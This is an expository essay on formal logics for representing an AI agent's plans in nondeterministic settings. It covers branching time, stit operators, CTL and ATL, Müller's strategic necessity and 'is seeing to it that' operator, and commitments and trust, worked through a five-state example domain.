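# Representing an AI agent's plans when the future is open, and judging whether a plan is robust

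## Plans when more than one future is possible

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out in advance which actions will take an agent from its present situation to a goal. In the simplest version, each action has exactly one result, so a plan can be a list of actions. The agent can reach the goal by carrying out the list, without checking its surroundings along the way.

Few real tasks can be planned as a fixed list of actions. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, give the example of a harbour robot that unloads a container from a ship and then parks it. The container ends up in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. The planner cannot predict which, because other ships are unloading at the same time. A parked container can go on to a gate, but a container in transit has to be moved again first. The third action must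 therefore be "deliver" in one case and "move" in the other, so no fixed list works for both. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Models*, also mention uncertainty from natural events, noisy sensing, and actions that fail or have imprecise results.

An agent facing an open future has to decide what it will do in each of several possible courses of events, only some of which it controls. A description of its plan has to represent these courses and show which differences between them the agent causes. Philosophers of time and computer scientists both do this with a tree that branches towards the future.

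### A domain with five states

In *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, Baral and Zhao describe a domain with five states, s1 to s5. The agent's goal is a condition p that holds only in s4. Some actions have one possible result and others have two.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | s2 or s3 |
| s1 | a6 | s5 |
| s2 | a2 | s4 |
| s2 | a5 | s4 or s5 |
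| s2 | a7 | s2 or s4 |
| s3 | a3 | s4 or s5 |
| s3 | a4 | s5 |
| any state | nop | the same state |

The last action, nop (short for "no operation"), means waiting. It is the only action available in s4 and s5, so an agent that reaches s4 keeps p permanently, and s5 is a dead end.

An agent in s2 can guarantee p by choosing a2. Its other options are riskier: a7 either achieves p or changes nothing, and a5 either achieves p or makes it permanently unreachable. An agent in s1 cannot guarantee p. The only action there that could lead to p is a1, which may take the agent to s3, where the only action that could lead to p may take it to s5 instead.

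### Moments, histories and what is settled

The tree of possible futures dates from 1958, when Saul Kripke sketched it in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Prior thought that philosophers paid too little attention to how possibilities change over time. Something that was possible yesterday may no longer be possible today.

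A moment is a point in the tree, with one past and possibly many futures. Formally, the tree is a set of moments ordered by "earlier than". If two different moments both come before a third, one of the two must come before the other, so branches can split but never rejoin. A history is one full path through the tree, representing a complete course of events. Formally, it is a maximal set of moments in which, for any two different moments, one is earlier than the other. "Maximal" means that no further moment can be added without violating this condition.

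Moments differ from states. For example, an agent that tries a7 in s2 without success is in s2 again, but at a later moment with a longer past. The table above describes a graph, with a loop at s2 and several paths into s4. We get the tree by starting at s1 and drawing a new node for every step, even one that leads back to an earlier state. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) similarly presents branching-time models as the result of running a nondeterministic automaton that models all the agents in a system.

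A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on every history that passes through that moment. Once the agent reaches s5, it is settled that p will never hold. At the first moment, in s1, it is not settled whether p will hold, because some histories lead to s4 and others to s5.

For this reason, the truth of a statement about the future can depend on the history as well as the moment. At the first moment, "p will hold" is true along the history that runs through a1, s2, a2 and s4, but false along the one that runs through a6 and s5. Logicians therefore evaluate such statements at a pair, written m/h, of a moment m and a history h that passes through it. "p will hold" is true at m/h if p is true at some later moment on h. Prior named this approach after William of Ockham but preferred another, which he named after Charles Peirce and which reads "will" as "will inevitably". Peircean statements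 can be evaluated at a moment alone, but every open prediction is then false. In s1, both "p will hold" and "p will never hold" would be false.

Some philosophers discuss marking one history, called the thin red line, as the one that will really happen and evaluating everything along it, but this causes trouble at moments off the line. Suppose that in the example the line runs through a1. A planner that compares a1 with a6 has to ask what would follow a6. But no moment after a6 is on the line, so every statement of the form "it will be the case that…" is false there, even "the agent will still be in s5". One could instead give each moment its own line, but Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green found that either the tree then collapses into a single line, or one loses the principle that whatever is so now was always going to be so. For example, if the line from s1 leads to s4, then even when the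 agent has landed in s5, it was false at s1 that it would land there.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the thin red line reply that a theory of truth has to cover only statements made at actual moments, since there are no others. That may be a good answer in a debate about assertion, but it is of little use to a planner, which spends much of its effort on branches that it will then avoid. Most logics of this kind therefore treat all branches alike. The pair m/h doesn't settle which history to use when somebody simply asserts that it will rain tomorrow. A planner can usually do without an answer, because it checks whether something holds in all histories of some kind, or in at least one.

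Prior and Belnap used the tree to represent an undetermined world, in which the branches are objectively possible continuations. The tree can also represent what a planner must allow for, whether or not the world is deterministic. Ghallab and colleagues point out that when an outcome depends on something the agent does not know, it can be useful to treat the outcome as nondeterministic. People already treat the output of random number generators this way, although many of these generators are deterministic programs.

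The same formulas work for both readings, but the condition of a single past fits the first better, because an agent may not know which of several incompatible pasts led to its present situation. *Time, Chance, and Action* (Haddawy, 1990) gives the example of a person who is unsure whether a train left on time. The train either did or did not, and the uncertainty is only in what the person knows. This problem does not arise in the five-state domain if the agent can see which state it is in and remembers what it has done.

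### What the agent controls

A bare tree does not show which agent brings about a branch. Stit logics, named for "sees to it that", add this information. In the standard definition, which Khaitovich (2022) sets out in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, a function takes each agent and each moment and divides the histories through that moment into non-overlapping sets, one for each of the agent's options. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) calls these sets "choice-cells". Each cell contains the histories that one option leaves open. By choosing an option, the agent narrows the future to one cell, but it cannot determine which history in that cell comes about.

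At the first moment in s1 the agent has three cells, for a1, a6 and waiting. The a1 cell contains histories that go through s2 and histories that go through s3, and the agent can do nothing at that moment to favour the former. In s2, by contrast, choosing a2 guarantees p, because p holds at the next moment on every history in the a2 cell. It is not settled in s2 that p will hold, since the agent might choose a5 and land in s5. Stit logics base their agency operators on this difference between what is settled whatever the agent chooses and what a choice guarantees.

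Planning researchers make the same distinction using terms from search. In *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, Nau (2025) separates "OR" branches, where the agent picks one of several available actions, from "AND" branches, where an action has several possible outcomes and the plan must handle them all.

Because cells must not overlap, histories in the example must record actions as well as states. In s2, the actions a2, a5 and a7 can all lead to s4. If a history were only a sequence of states, the history s1, s2, s4, s4 and so on would belong to three cells at once. The tree therefore needs separate moments for s4 reached by the key, by the kick and by the rattle. Leaving aside moments at which the agent waits, this gives the tree eight moments that are two steps from the start and reached through a1, compared with five in a tree of states alone.

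*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) states the principle of "no choice between undivided histories": if two histories still run together at the next moment, no agent has a choice now that realises one and excludes the other. An agent in s1 can choose a1. It can plan whether to use the key or kick the door, but it cannot yet choose between them, because the histories in which it does these things both pass through the same moment in s2.

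When several agents act at once, stit logics also require their choices to be independent. Any cell of one agent and any cell of another at the same moment must have at least one history in common. For example, if two robots at a junction can each go or stop, there must be a history on which both go, even if it ends in a collision.

In the five-state domain, treating nature as one more agent would violate independence. Nature would need one cell for "a1 leads to s2" and another for "a1 leads to s3", and independence requires each of these to share a history with the agent's a6 cell. But the a6 cell contains only one history, on which the agent stays in s5 forever, and one history cannot lie in two separate cells. It is simpler to give nature no cells. Nature then determines whatever remains open within the agent's cell after other agents have made their choices.

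None of this assigns probabilities. A planner that knows only that a1 leads to s2 or s3 has no reason to treat the two outcomes as equally likely, and Ghallab and colleagues warn against interpreting a nondeterministic model as a probabilistic one with equal odds. A tree can include probabilities when they are available. Haddawy defines them over the histories that are still possible at a given time, so past events always have probability zero or one.

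### Sequences, policies, strategies and intentions

The word "plan" covers several different objects, and the example is rich enough to tell them apart.

An action sequence is a fixed list, such as "a1, then a2". This one succeeds if a1 leads to s2. If a1 leads to s3, it fails, because a2 is not available there and the list includes no alternative.

A contingent plan specifies different actions for different outcomes, such as "do a1; if that leads to s2, do a2; if it leads to s3, do a3".

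A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. One policy for the example assigns a1 to s1, a2 to s2 and a3 to s3. Baral and Zhao add the convention that the agent waits in any state for which the policy lists no action. The example policy produces the same behaviour as the contingent plan just given. However, the policy "in s2, do a7" covers any number of failed attempts at a7, while a contingent plan that lists its cases one by one can cover only a finite number.

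A policy of this kind cannot keep track of how many times the agent has tried something, because it prescribes the same action every time the agent returns to a state. Nau gives the example of an agent told to try a door twice, go through if it opens, and otherwise go to another door. No such policy can express this instruction, because the door is in the same state after one failure as after two, and only the agent's record differs. Ghallab and colleagues use the term "policy with memory" for a rule that takes into account the states visited so far.

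In the tree, the counterpart of a policy is a strategy, a function that picks one of the agent's choice cells at each moment. Because every moment has its own past, a strategy can depend on how many times the agent has already tried an action. For example, "In s2, try a7 twice, then use a2" is a strategy but not a policy. Any policy that assigns a single action to each state yields a strategy that picks the same action at all moments that share a state.

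A strategy also covers moments that may never come. For example, a strategy that begins with a1 must still pick a cell for the moment after the agent has waited one step in s1, even though an agent following the strategy never waits there. The admitted histories at a given moment are those that can still occur if the agent follows its strategy from that moment on. If the agent takes a1 in s1, a2 in s2 and a3 in s3, only three histories in the whole tree are admitted: one through s2 to s4, one through s3 to s4, and one through s3 to s5.

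An intention is a commitment to an end or an action that guides later choices, not just a prediction of what the agent will do. If an agent intends p and reaches s3, it has a reason to choose a3 over a4, whereas an agent that only predicted p has no such reason and may revise its forecast. We cannot tell from the three admitted histories which kind of agent this is. One of those histories ends in s5, and an agent that takes a3 for the sake of p does not intend to end up there.

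### Temporal operators and path quantifiers

Stating what a plan should achieve requires a language for describing whole courses of events. Computer scientists use four main operators, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* explains. On a given history, "next φ" (X φ) is true if φ holds at the next moment. "Always φ" (G φ) requires φ to hold at every moment from now on, and "eventually φ" (F φ) requires it to hold at some moment from now on. "φ until ψ" (φ U ψ) requires ψ to hold at some point and φ to hold at every moment from now until then. The encyclopedia's example of "until" is "I will keep trying until I succeed".

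In one history, the agent reaches s2, tries the door twice without success and opens it on the third attempt. At the first moment in s2, F p and "in s2 until in s4" are true, and G not-p is false. If every attempt fails instead, the agent stays in s2 forever, but "in s2 until in s4" is false because it is true only if the agent eventually reaches s4. Computer scientists normally count the present as part of the future, so F p is true as soon as the agent is in s4, whereas philosophers normally start the future at the next moment.

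These operators describe one history at a time. Two path quantifiers are used with them to describe the tree. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here", where a path is the part of a history that starts at the present. Computer scientists use A the way others use "it is settled that". The most widely used languages with these quantifiers are the computation tree logics CTL and CTL*. *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) presents CTL as an older branching-time logic extended with the "until" operator.

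In CTL, every temporal operator must have a path quantifier directly in front of it, as in A F p. Every formula can therefore be evaluated at a state without specifying a history, which makes CTL a relative of Prior's Peircean logic. CTL* lifts this restriction and corresponds to his Ockhamist logic. It allows formulas such as E G F p, "on some path, p holds again and again", which could describe a patrol robot that keeps returning to its charger. The time needed to check a CTL formula against a finite model grows only in proportion to the size of each, but checking CTL* formulas is considerably harder.

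Applied to the five states, with waiting allowed everywhere, some simple formulas come out as follows.

| Formula | Meaning | States where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| E F p | on some path, p holds eventually | s1, s2, s3, s4 |
| A F p | on all paths, p holds eventually | s4 |
| E X p | on some path, p holds at the next moment | s2, s3, s4 |
| E G not-p | on some path, p never holds | s1, s2, s3, s5 |
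| A G not-p | on all paths, p never holds | s5 |

In the second row, A F p is false in s2, even though an agent there has the key and can guarantee p, because the quantifiers range over everything the agent could do, including kicking the door or waiting forever. E F p has the opposite defect. It is true in s1 even of an agent that is about to take a6 and lose its chance of reaching p. Baral and Zhao concluded that a planning agent's goal must be able to refer to the paths that the agent's own policy leaves open, which neither A nor E can do.

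## Adding a plan to a logic of choices

Stit operators cover only the choice cell that an agent picks at one moment, while the path quantifiers A and E range over everything the agent could do. One choice cell is enough to describe a single action, but a plan concerns many moments, most of them in the future. In *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Müller therefore proposed adding the agent's strategy to the logic, alongside the moment and the history.

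### What a single choice guarantees

For the simplest stit operator, cstit, "α cstit φ" is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice cell of agent α as h. The history h lies in exactly one cell, so it also determines which option the agent takes at m.

On a history where the agent in s2 uses the key (a2), it sees to it that F p, because every history in that cell reaches s4. On a history where it kicks the door (a5) and gets through, F p is also true, but the agent doesn't see to it, because another history in the same cell ends in s5.

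With cstit alone, every agent sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, and an agent stuck in s5 sees to it that p never holds. The deliberative operator, dstit, rules out such cases by also requiring that φ be false on at least one history through m. The agent with the key still meets both conditions, since it could have kicked the door and ended up in s5.

The achievement operator, astit, relates a present result to an earlier choice. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, explains that it needs "instants", sets of moments that share a clock time on different histories. The agent has seen to it that φ if its choice at some earlier moment guaranteed φ at the present instant, and φ is false at this instant on another history through that moment. An agent that has just used the key has achieved p in this sense, because it would still be in s2 if it had waited. An agent that kicked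 the door and was lucky has not achieved p in this sense, because kicking did not guarantee p.

### Actions that nobody finishes

All three operators imply that φ is true. For cstit and dstit, φ holds throughout the cell containing h, so it holds on h. For astit, the earlier choice guaranteed φ at a set of moments that includes the present one. The implication suits finished actions, because if someone has peeled an apple, the apple no longer has its skin.

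A sentence about an action in progress, such as "Carlos is building a house", can be true even if Carlos gives up and no house ever exists. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. Müller distinguishes outside interruptions, as when a bus hits John while he is crossing the street, from cases where the agent abandons the action, as when God is creating a unicorn and changes his mind. He suggests that philosophers of action overlooked the problem because they mostly followed Donald Davidson in studying finished actions, such as buttering toast. Elizabeth Anscombe, by contrast, used examples of people in the middle of pumping water or making tea.

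Müller's main example is a person peeling an apple. She decided to peel it some time ago and has since chosen to keep peeling. Before she finishes, she will face more choices, which she can't make yet. She has defaults for them, but she will be free to depart from a default when the time comes. If she does, it will still be true that she was peeling the apple.

Müller derives a formal test from this. Let P φ mean that φ was true at some earlier moment. An operator O for "is doing" must allow a situation in which P O φ is true although φ, P φ and F φ are all false. If φ means "the apple will be peeled", this describes a person who was peeling an apple that never gets peeled. The three stit operators fail this test in every model, because "α stit φ" implies φ at each moment, so if "α stit φ" was true in the past, φ was true then too.

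A claim about a smaller result, such as "the person sees to it that the next strip of skin comes off", is equally true of somebody who wants only one strip to garnish a drink. The two people differ in what they would do next, and a single choice cell contains no information about that.

### Having a strategy and following one

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which computer scientists use to verify systems of several agents, already deals with whole strategies. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true if the agents in group A have strategies that together guarantee F φ, whatever the other agents do. In the five-state domain, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F p is true in s2 and s4 only. This corrects a fault of A F p, which was false in s2 merely because the agent could kick the door. However, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F p describes only what the agent could ensure, not what it is committed to, so it is true in s2 even if the agent is about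 to kick the door or has resolved to wait there forever.

ATL also drops commitments when one of its operators occurs inside another. In s2, the agent has a strategy of waiting, on which p stays false forever but the agent can always make p true at the next moment. To do so, it would have to pick up the key and abandon the strategy that the outer operator introduced. If the agent is committed to waiting, the inner claim of ability is true only in the sense that the agent could change its mind.

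In *CTL.STIT* (2010), Broersen concluded that ATL needs a way to express that a group is currently performing a strategy. He added an operator, [A sstit], for what group A's current strategy guarantees. ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ then becomes "possibly, [A sstit]F φ", where "possibly" ranges over all the strategies the agents might adopt.

Broersen wanted the operator partly for conditional claims, such as "if agent 1 keeps the communication channel open, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement". An ordinary conditional in his logic does not capture this claim, because its consequent, "possibly, agents 2 and 3 ensure an agreement", requires them to succeed against every strategy of agent 1, including those that close the channel. If they need the channel, the conditional is false even when agent 1 keeps it open. A correct version must hold agent 1's strategy fixed while varying the strategies of agents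 2 and 3.

The new operator does not solve the problem of the unpeeled apple either. Broersen evaluates formulas only where the history complies with every agent's current strategy, and the strategies stay the same along that history. So [A sstit]F φ implies F φ, and an agent that performs a strategy always performs it to the end. As Broersen notes, his logic also gives up the principle of no choice between undivided histories, since choosing a strategy now fixes later choices. The apple peeler, for example, would be choosing now between histories that separate only at her next decision.

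### Strategies for agents that cannot see everything

Standard ATL also doesn't represent what agents know. Suppose a safe's code is either 17 or 42, and the safe locks permanently after a wrong entry. Whichever code is right, there is a strategy that opens the safe, which is to enter that code. According to ATL, anyone standing in front of the safe is therefore able to open it, even someone who doesn't know which code is right.

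To avoid this, logicians restrict ATL to uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action at any two moments that the agent cannot tell apart. "Enter the right code" is not uniform for an agent who doesn't know the code. "Enter 17" is uniform, but it works only if the code is 17. We can therefore credit the agent with a useful ability only if a single uniform strategy succeeds from every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and no strategy for opening the safe meets this condition.

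Uniformity makes sense only if actions have names. Two moments on different branches share no histories, so their choice cells share none either, and a plain stit model gives no basis for matching a cell at one moment with a particular cell at the other. Broersen leaves action names out because they never appear in ATL formulas, and he defines a strategy directly as a set of histories. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, interpret stit logic on models in which choices have action names. Such models can support a definition of uniform strategies once we add a record of which states each agent can tell apart.

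### The strategy as an index

Müller leaves the choice cells as they are and evaluates formulas at a moment m, a history h and a strategy s. For simplicity, he assumes a single agent whose strategy is total (it covers every moment) and strict (it picks exactly one cell at each moment). The strategy specifies what the agent does by default, and the cells show what else the agent is free to do.

Müller writes Admh(s, m) for the histories that s admits from m onwards:

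h ∈ Admh(s, m) if and only if h passes through m, and h ∈ s(m′) for every moment m′ on h with m ≤ m′.

This formula corrects the one printed in Müller's paper, and the completeness proof discussed below shows why the correction is needed. Müller also excludes "busy choosers", who face infinitely many real choices in finite time. Without them, every total strategy admits at least one history from every moment.

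Two kinds of necessity are now available. [h]φ means that φ is settled. The new operator [hs], strategic necessity, considers only the admitted histories:

[hs]φ is true at m/h/s if and only if φ is true at m/h′/s for every h′ in Admh(s, m).

Whatever is settled is also strategically necessary, but not the other way round. Müller then defines "α is seeing to it that φ", or istit, as guaranteed by the strategy but not settled anyway:

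α istit φ = [hs]φ and not [h]φ.

In a small example tree, a cook has started peeling an apple at moment m0 and can either peel or stop. If she peels, she reaches m1, where she can again peel or stop. The apple is fully peeled after she peels at both moments, and once she stops she cannot resume.

| History | Choice at m0 | Choice at m1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | peel | peel | the apple is peeled |
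| h2 | peel | stop | the apple is never peeled |
| h3 | stop | none | the apple is never peeled |

The cook's strategy s is to peel at both moments. From m0, s admits only h1, so "the apple will be peeled" is strategically necessary there. The sentence is not settled, because h2 and h3 also pass through m0. The cook is therefore seeing to it that the apple will be peeled.

None of her choices at m0 guarantees this. The cell for peeling contains both h1 and h2, so the dstit statement is false at m0 even on h1, where she finishes. The statement becomes true only at her last choice.

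Suppose the cook peels at m0 and stops at m1, so h2 is the actual course of events. At the moment after she stops, the apple is not peeled, never was and never will be. But if we keep s as the index and look back to m0, it's true that she was seeing to it that the apple would be peeled. Both of her choices were real, and nothing in the tree forced her to follow the default. This is the situation Müller's test requires.

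The truth of an istit statement depends only on the moment and the strategy, not on the history at which we evaluate it. So even on h3, where the cook is about to put down the knife at m0, she counts as seeing to it that the apple will be peeled. The definition has no condition about the past, so it would also apply to a cook who has the same strategy but is still reading the newspaper. Müller's informal description of peeling does mention a past decision and a series of choices made since. To distinguish doing something from merely being set to do it, one would have to add a condition about past choices.

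Müller compares his proposal with that of the linguist David Dowty, who analysed the progressive using "inertia" futures, in which events take their expected course without interference. Müller objects that Dowty doesn't explain what makes a future an inertia future, whereas a strategy determines exactly which histories it admits. This is an advantage in the case of the cook. But a tree can be falling even if somebody catches it at the last moment, and because trees have no strategies, istit can account for the progressive only as applied to agents.

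It also has the problem of the safe. A total strategy may pick the cell for 17 at one moment and the cell for 42 at another moment that looks the same to the agent. "The agent is seeing to it that the safe will open" is true when evaluated with that strategy. A strategy meant to represent a plan the agent could have should be uniform.

### Ability, refraining and changes of mind

Müller describes what an agent could do by varying its strategy. A strategy s′ is an alternative to s at m if it differs from s at most at m and later moments. The formula ⟨s⟩φ is true if φ is true for some alternative to the present strategy. The formula ⟨s⟩[hs]φ therefore means that the agent could change its strategy in a way that guarantees φ, which for a single agent amounts to ATL's ⟨⟨α⟩⟩φ. If this holds and φ is not already settled, the agent could be seeing to it that φ.

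These operators distinguish the two readings of the example in which the agent waits in s2. At every moment while the agent follows the waiting strategy, ⟨s⟩[hs]X p is true and [hs]X p is false.

Refraining means not doing something that one could do. In Müller's notation, the agent refrains from φ if "α istit φ" is false but ⟨s⟩(α istit φ) is true. In s2, an agent whose strategy is to wait forever refrains from seeing to it that F p. An agent that plans to kick the door also refrains by this definition, because kicking does not guarantee F p and using the key would. The word fits this agent less naturally, since it may be trying as hard as it can to reach s4.

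In older stit logic with the dstit operator, an agent α refrains from φ exactly when it sees to it that it does not see to it that φ. Suppose α could see to it that φ on some history h but has chosen a different cell, in which φ is not guaranteed. Then "α dstit φ" is true on h but false throughout the chosen cell, so α sees to it that "α dstit φ" is false.

The same definition of refraining is useless for istit. If "α istit φ" is false at a moment with strategy s, it is false there on every history, so its falsity is settled. An agent can't be seeing to what is settled, so "α is seeing to it that it is not seeing to it that φ" is a contradiction. Müller defends the definition by ability partly by arguing that people rarely speak of refraining as an ongoing activity, although he mentions "I was actively refraining from hitting the guy" as a possible counterexample.

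Müller's treatment of the index also causes difficulties when an agent changes its mind. The context supplies the agent's current strategy, just as it supplies the present moment, and the tense operators shift the moment but keep the strategy. Suppose that at m1 the cook replaces s with s′, which prescribes stopping, and then stops. Her current strategy is now s′, which admits only h2 from m0. The statement "she was seeing to it that the apple would be peeled" is therefore false when evaluated with s′.

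If she had stopped against her own plan without adopting a new one, the current strategy would still be s and the statement would be true. So the formalism handles weakness of will better than a change of mind, although God's abandoned unicorn was one of the cases it was meant to cover. We can fix this by giving the agent a strategy at each moment and using the strategy it had at m0 to evaluate an istit statement about m0. This record of strategies would also show when an agent revised its plan.

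### The axioms and two misprints

Müller gives axioms for settledness and strategic necessity, treating φ as a black box. All that matters at any moment is the set H of histories through it and the non-empty subset A that the strategy admits. Let □₁ mean "on all histories in H" and □₂ "on all histories in A", with ◇₁ and ◇₂ meaning "on some history" in each set. The system adds eight axioms to the usual rules of modal logic for both boxes. The table gives axiom 5₂ in corrected form.

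| Name | Axiom | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | □₁φ → φ | what is settled is true |
| 4₁ | □₁φ → □₁□₁φ | if something is settled, that is settled too |
| 5₁ | ◇₁φ → □₁◇₁φ | if something is possible, that is settled |
| D₂ | □₂φ → ◇₂φ | the strategy admits at least one history |
| 4₂ | □₂φ → □₂□₂φ | if the strategy guarantees φ, it guarantees that it does |
| 5₂ | ◇₂φ → □₂◇₂φ | if the strategy leaves φ open, it guarantees that it does |
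| I₁ | ◇₂φ → ◇₁φ | every admitted history is possible |
| I₂ | ◇₂φ → □₁◇₂φ | the set of admitted histories is the same from every history through the moment |

The logic omits axiom T, □₂φ → φ, so an agent can depart from its plan. Logicians often use the same axioms, D, 4 and 5, for belief, which can be false much as a plan can go unfulfilled.

In the paper, axiom 5₂ is ◇₂φ → □₂◇₁φ. This is almost certainly a misprint for ◇₂φ → □₂◇₂φ, because Müller describes the three axioms for the second box as those of the standard system KD45, whose Euclidean axiom uses the same diamond on both sides. The printed formula is true but weaker. The misprint doesn't affect the logic, since the other axioms already imply the correct version. By I₂, ◇₂φ implies □₁◇₂φ. By I₁, whatever holds on all histories in H holds on all those in A, so □₂◇₂φ follows.

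The printed definition of the admitted histories needs more repair. It requires h ∈ s(m′) for all moments m′ with m < m′, without restricting m′ to moments on h. A history can belong to s(m′) only if it passes through m′, and no history passes through moments on two different branches. So if the histories through m divide later on, the printed definition admits none of them. Ming Xu's chapter in Müller's 2014 volume includes the restriction. There, a strategy admits a history if the history lies in the chosen cell at every moment on it for which the strategy is defined.

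The printed condition also starts just after m, so it omits the strategy's choice at m. Müller's completeness proof requires that choice. To prove that every formula true in all models follows from the axioms, he starts from a formula that does not follow from them and obtains sets H and A, with A ⊆ H, for which the formula is false at some history. He then builds a matching tree in which a first moment m0 has two successors, m1 and m2. All the histories in A run through m1, and the rest of H run through m2. (If A is the whole of H, the tree must omit m2.) The agent chooses between m1 and m2, and the strategy picks m1.

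The proof works only if the strategy admits, from m0, exactly the histories in A. If the definition leaves out the choice at m0, nothing excludes the histories through m2, and the strategy admits all of H. Replacing m < m′ with m ≤ m′ includes that choice, so the strategy admits exactly A. Müller's explanation that the agent follows the strategy "starting at m" supports this correction.

The theorem covers only the relation between the two boxes at one moment, but the definitions also have consequences for how a plan develops over time. As long as the agent follows its strategy, the set of admitted histories can only shrink, so a guarantee that an event will happen holds until the event occurs. Once the agent departs from the strategy, the guarantee may be lost, as the cook's is at the moment after she stops. Expressing principles of this kind requires temporal operators, which Müller's axioms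 leave out.

### What a computer can check

Researchers have since studied stit logics with such operators, mostly for time that advances in discrete steps. They usually ask whether the logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is satisfiable. Boudou and Lorini combined the full language of CTL* with stit operators. The resulting logic is undecidable if it has an operator for every group of agents, but the part with operators only for individual agents is decidable.

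Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, gave a complete set of axioms for a logic with operators for "next", "until", settledness, the choice of each agent, the choice of all agents together, and what each agent ought to do. They also proved the logic decidable. They intended it for legal reasoning, where one person can have the power to change another's duties at the next moment.

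Their logic has no strategy index, but it can express strategic necessity for one given plan. Let the letter *ok* be true at a moment on a history if the agent's choice there agrees with the plan. Two requirements apply from the present moment onwards, on every history. If *ok* is true on one history in a choice cell of the agent, it must be true on all of them, since the plan concerns what the agent chooses and not what happens afterwards. And at least one history through each moment must have *ok* true from then on. With G including the present, [hs]φ then becomes

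[h](G *ok* → φ),

or "φ is true on every history on which the agent follows the plan from now on". The logic can express both requirements, so an algorithm can decide whether a list of istit statements about one plan is consistent. It's important that Rong and Ding allow a letter to differ in truth value between histories through the same moment, because *ok* has to be true of one choice and false of another.

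This translation doesn't cover Müller's ⟨s⟩, which involves searching for a different plan. Also, a decidable problem can still take a very long time to solve. For a closely related temporal stit logic without the operator for all agents together, Rong and Ding cite a proof that satisfiability is complete for doubly exponential time. A planner that only has to check a formula against a given finite model faces a different and often much easier problem.

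Models like Rong and Ding's can also leave out some histories. They may contain, for each number n, a history on which the agent in s2 rattles the door n times before it opens, but no history on which the door stays shut forever. In such a model, a strategy of always rattling guarantees F p, but in the full tree it doesn't. The second requirement above has to specify a history that follows the plan forever, because a tree that omits histories might contain every finite part of such a history without containing the whole.

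### Plans with gaps

No person or machine has a strategy that covers every moment and always specifies the most detailed option. Carlos may have no idea what he would do if his roofer went bankrupt. Müller begins with a looser notion, a partial function that may leave several choice cells open, and then adopts total and strict strategies for simplicity. We can remove this simplification to test what it contributes.

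Suppose that a plan leaves every option open in situations it doesn't cover. If Carlos has not decided between tiles and slate, and either would give him a finished house, his plan still guarantees the house. But if his plan doesn't cover the roofer's bankruptcy, and he could then give up, some histories that the plan admits contain no house. Carlos would not count as building a house, even though people would ordinarily say that he is. Representing his plan as a total strategy avoids this result, but only by attributing to him decisions he has not made.

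A general instruction such as "never do anything that makes the house impossible" is too weak to fill such gaps. In s2 of the five-state domain, it forbids kicking the door but permits using the key, rattling and waiting. This guarantees that the agent stays out of s5, but it does not guarantee F p, because an agent can wait forever without making p impossible. A plan can leave many details open and still guarantee that something bad never happens, but to guarantee that something good eventually happens, it must at some point rule out further delay.

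Totality raises a separate question about moments that the agent reaches only by departing from its plan. Xu works with partial strategies and calls one "primary" if it covers only moments that can arise when the agent follows it, and "complete" if it covers all the moments in the region under study that lie on admitted histories. A strategy that is both seems closer to what people normally mean by a plan. In the domain, one such strategy is to do a1 in s1, a2 in s2 and a3 in s3, and to wait in s4 and s5. It doesn't specify what to do after a wasted step in s1.

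However, the off-plan moments can contain information about commitment. Suppose, in the apple example, that a cook can resume peeling after she stops. One cook's strategy is to peel without a break, and to leave the apple if she stops. A second cook's strategy is the same, except that she picks the apple up again if she stops. From m0 the two strategies admit the same single history, so the same istit statements about the apple are true of both cooks there. After a lapse at m1, only the second cook's strategy still guarantees a peeled apple. We need the total strategies to describe this difference, even if neither cook thought about it in advance.

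For these reasons, it is better to represent a plan as a set of permitted options at each moment the agent has considered, with some allowance for lapses, than as a total and strict strategy. The definitions of strategic necessity and istit can stay the same as long as the plan admits at least one history. What the agent counts as doing then depends on how much it has decided.

Whichever type of strategy we use, istit covers every unsettled result that the strategy guarantees, including side effects the agent does not aim at.

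### Living up to a commitment

Plans can be more or less demanding, as well as more or less specific. Müller (2006), in *A Question of Trust*, applies this idea to promises and other commitments, which can be more or less stringent. He orders an agent's possible strategies by how stringent they are. An agent lives up to a commitment if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires.

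Living up to a commitment is different from fulfilling it. Suppose the agent in the five-state domain has promised to bring about p, and the promise requires it to take the safest route available. If it kicks the door in s2 although it has the key, and gets through, it has fulfilled the promise without living up to it. If it takes a3 in s3, the only action that could lead to p, and lands in s5, it has lived up to the promise but not fulfilled it. Müller (2008), in *Living up to one's commitments*, argues that trust depends mainly on whether agents live up to their commitments. This is plausible, since succeeding with a lucky kick is a poor reason to rely on the agent again.

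Müller's classification in the 2008 paper is of the right kind because it grades what an agent does with respect to a given commitment. Strategies could instead be ordered by the histories they admit, so that one strategy is more stringent than another if it admits only some of the other's histories. This ordering cannot rank one total and strict strategy above another, because where two of them first diverge, each admits histories that the other excludes. The ordering works for strategies that leave options open, but it ignores what the agent has promised. A person who has promised to return a book and resolves to wear a green coat until then has ruled out many histories without becoming any more reliable about the book.

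Müller also suggests measuring an agent's trustworthiness by averaging over such assessments. A plain average would count a forgotten coffee as heavily as a forgotten child, so anyone applying the measure would need to weight the assessments. They would also need to find out what the agent's strategy was. A single run shows the agent's choices only at the moments it reached, and many strategies would produce the same choices there. If an agent is in s2 and uses the key, the run doesn't show whether it would have taken a3 in s3 or given up.

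## Intended ends, side effects and plans for contingencies

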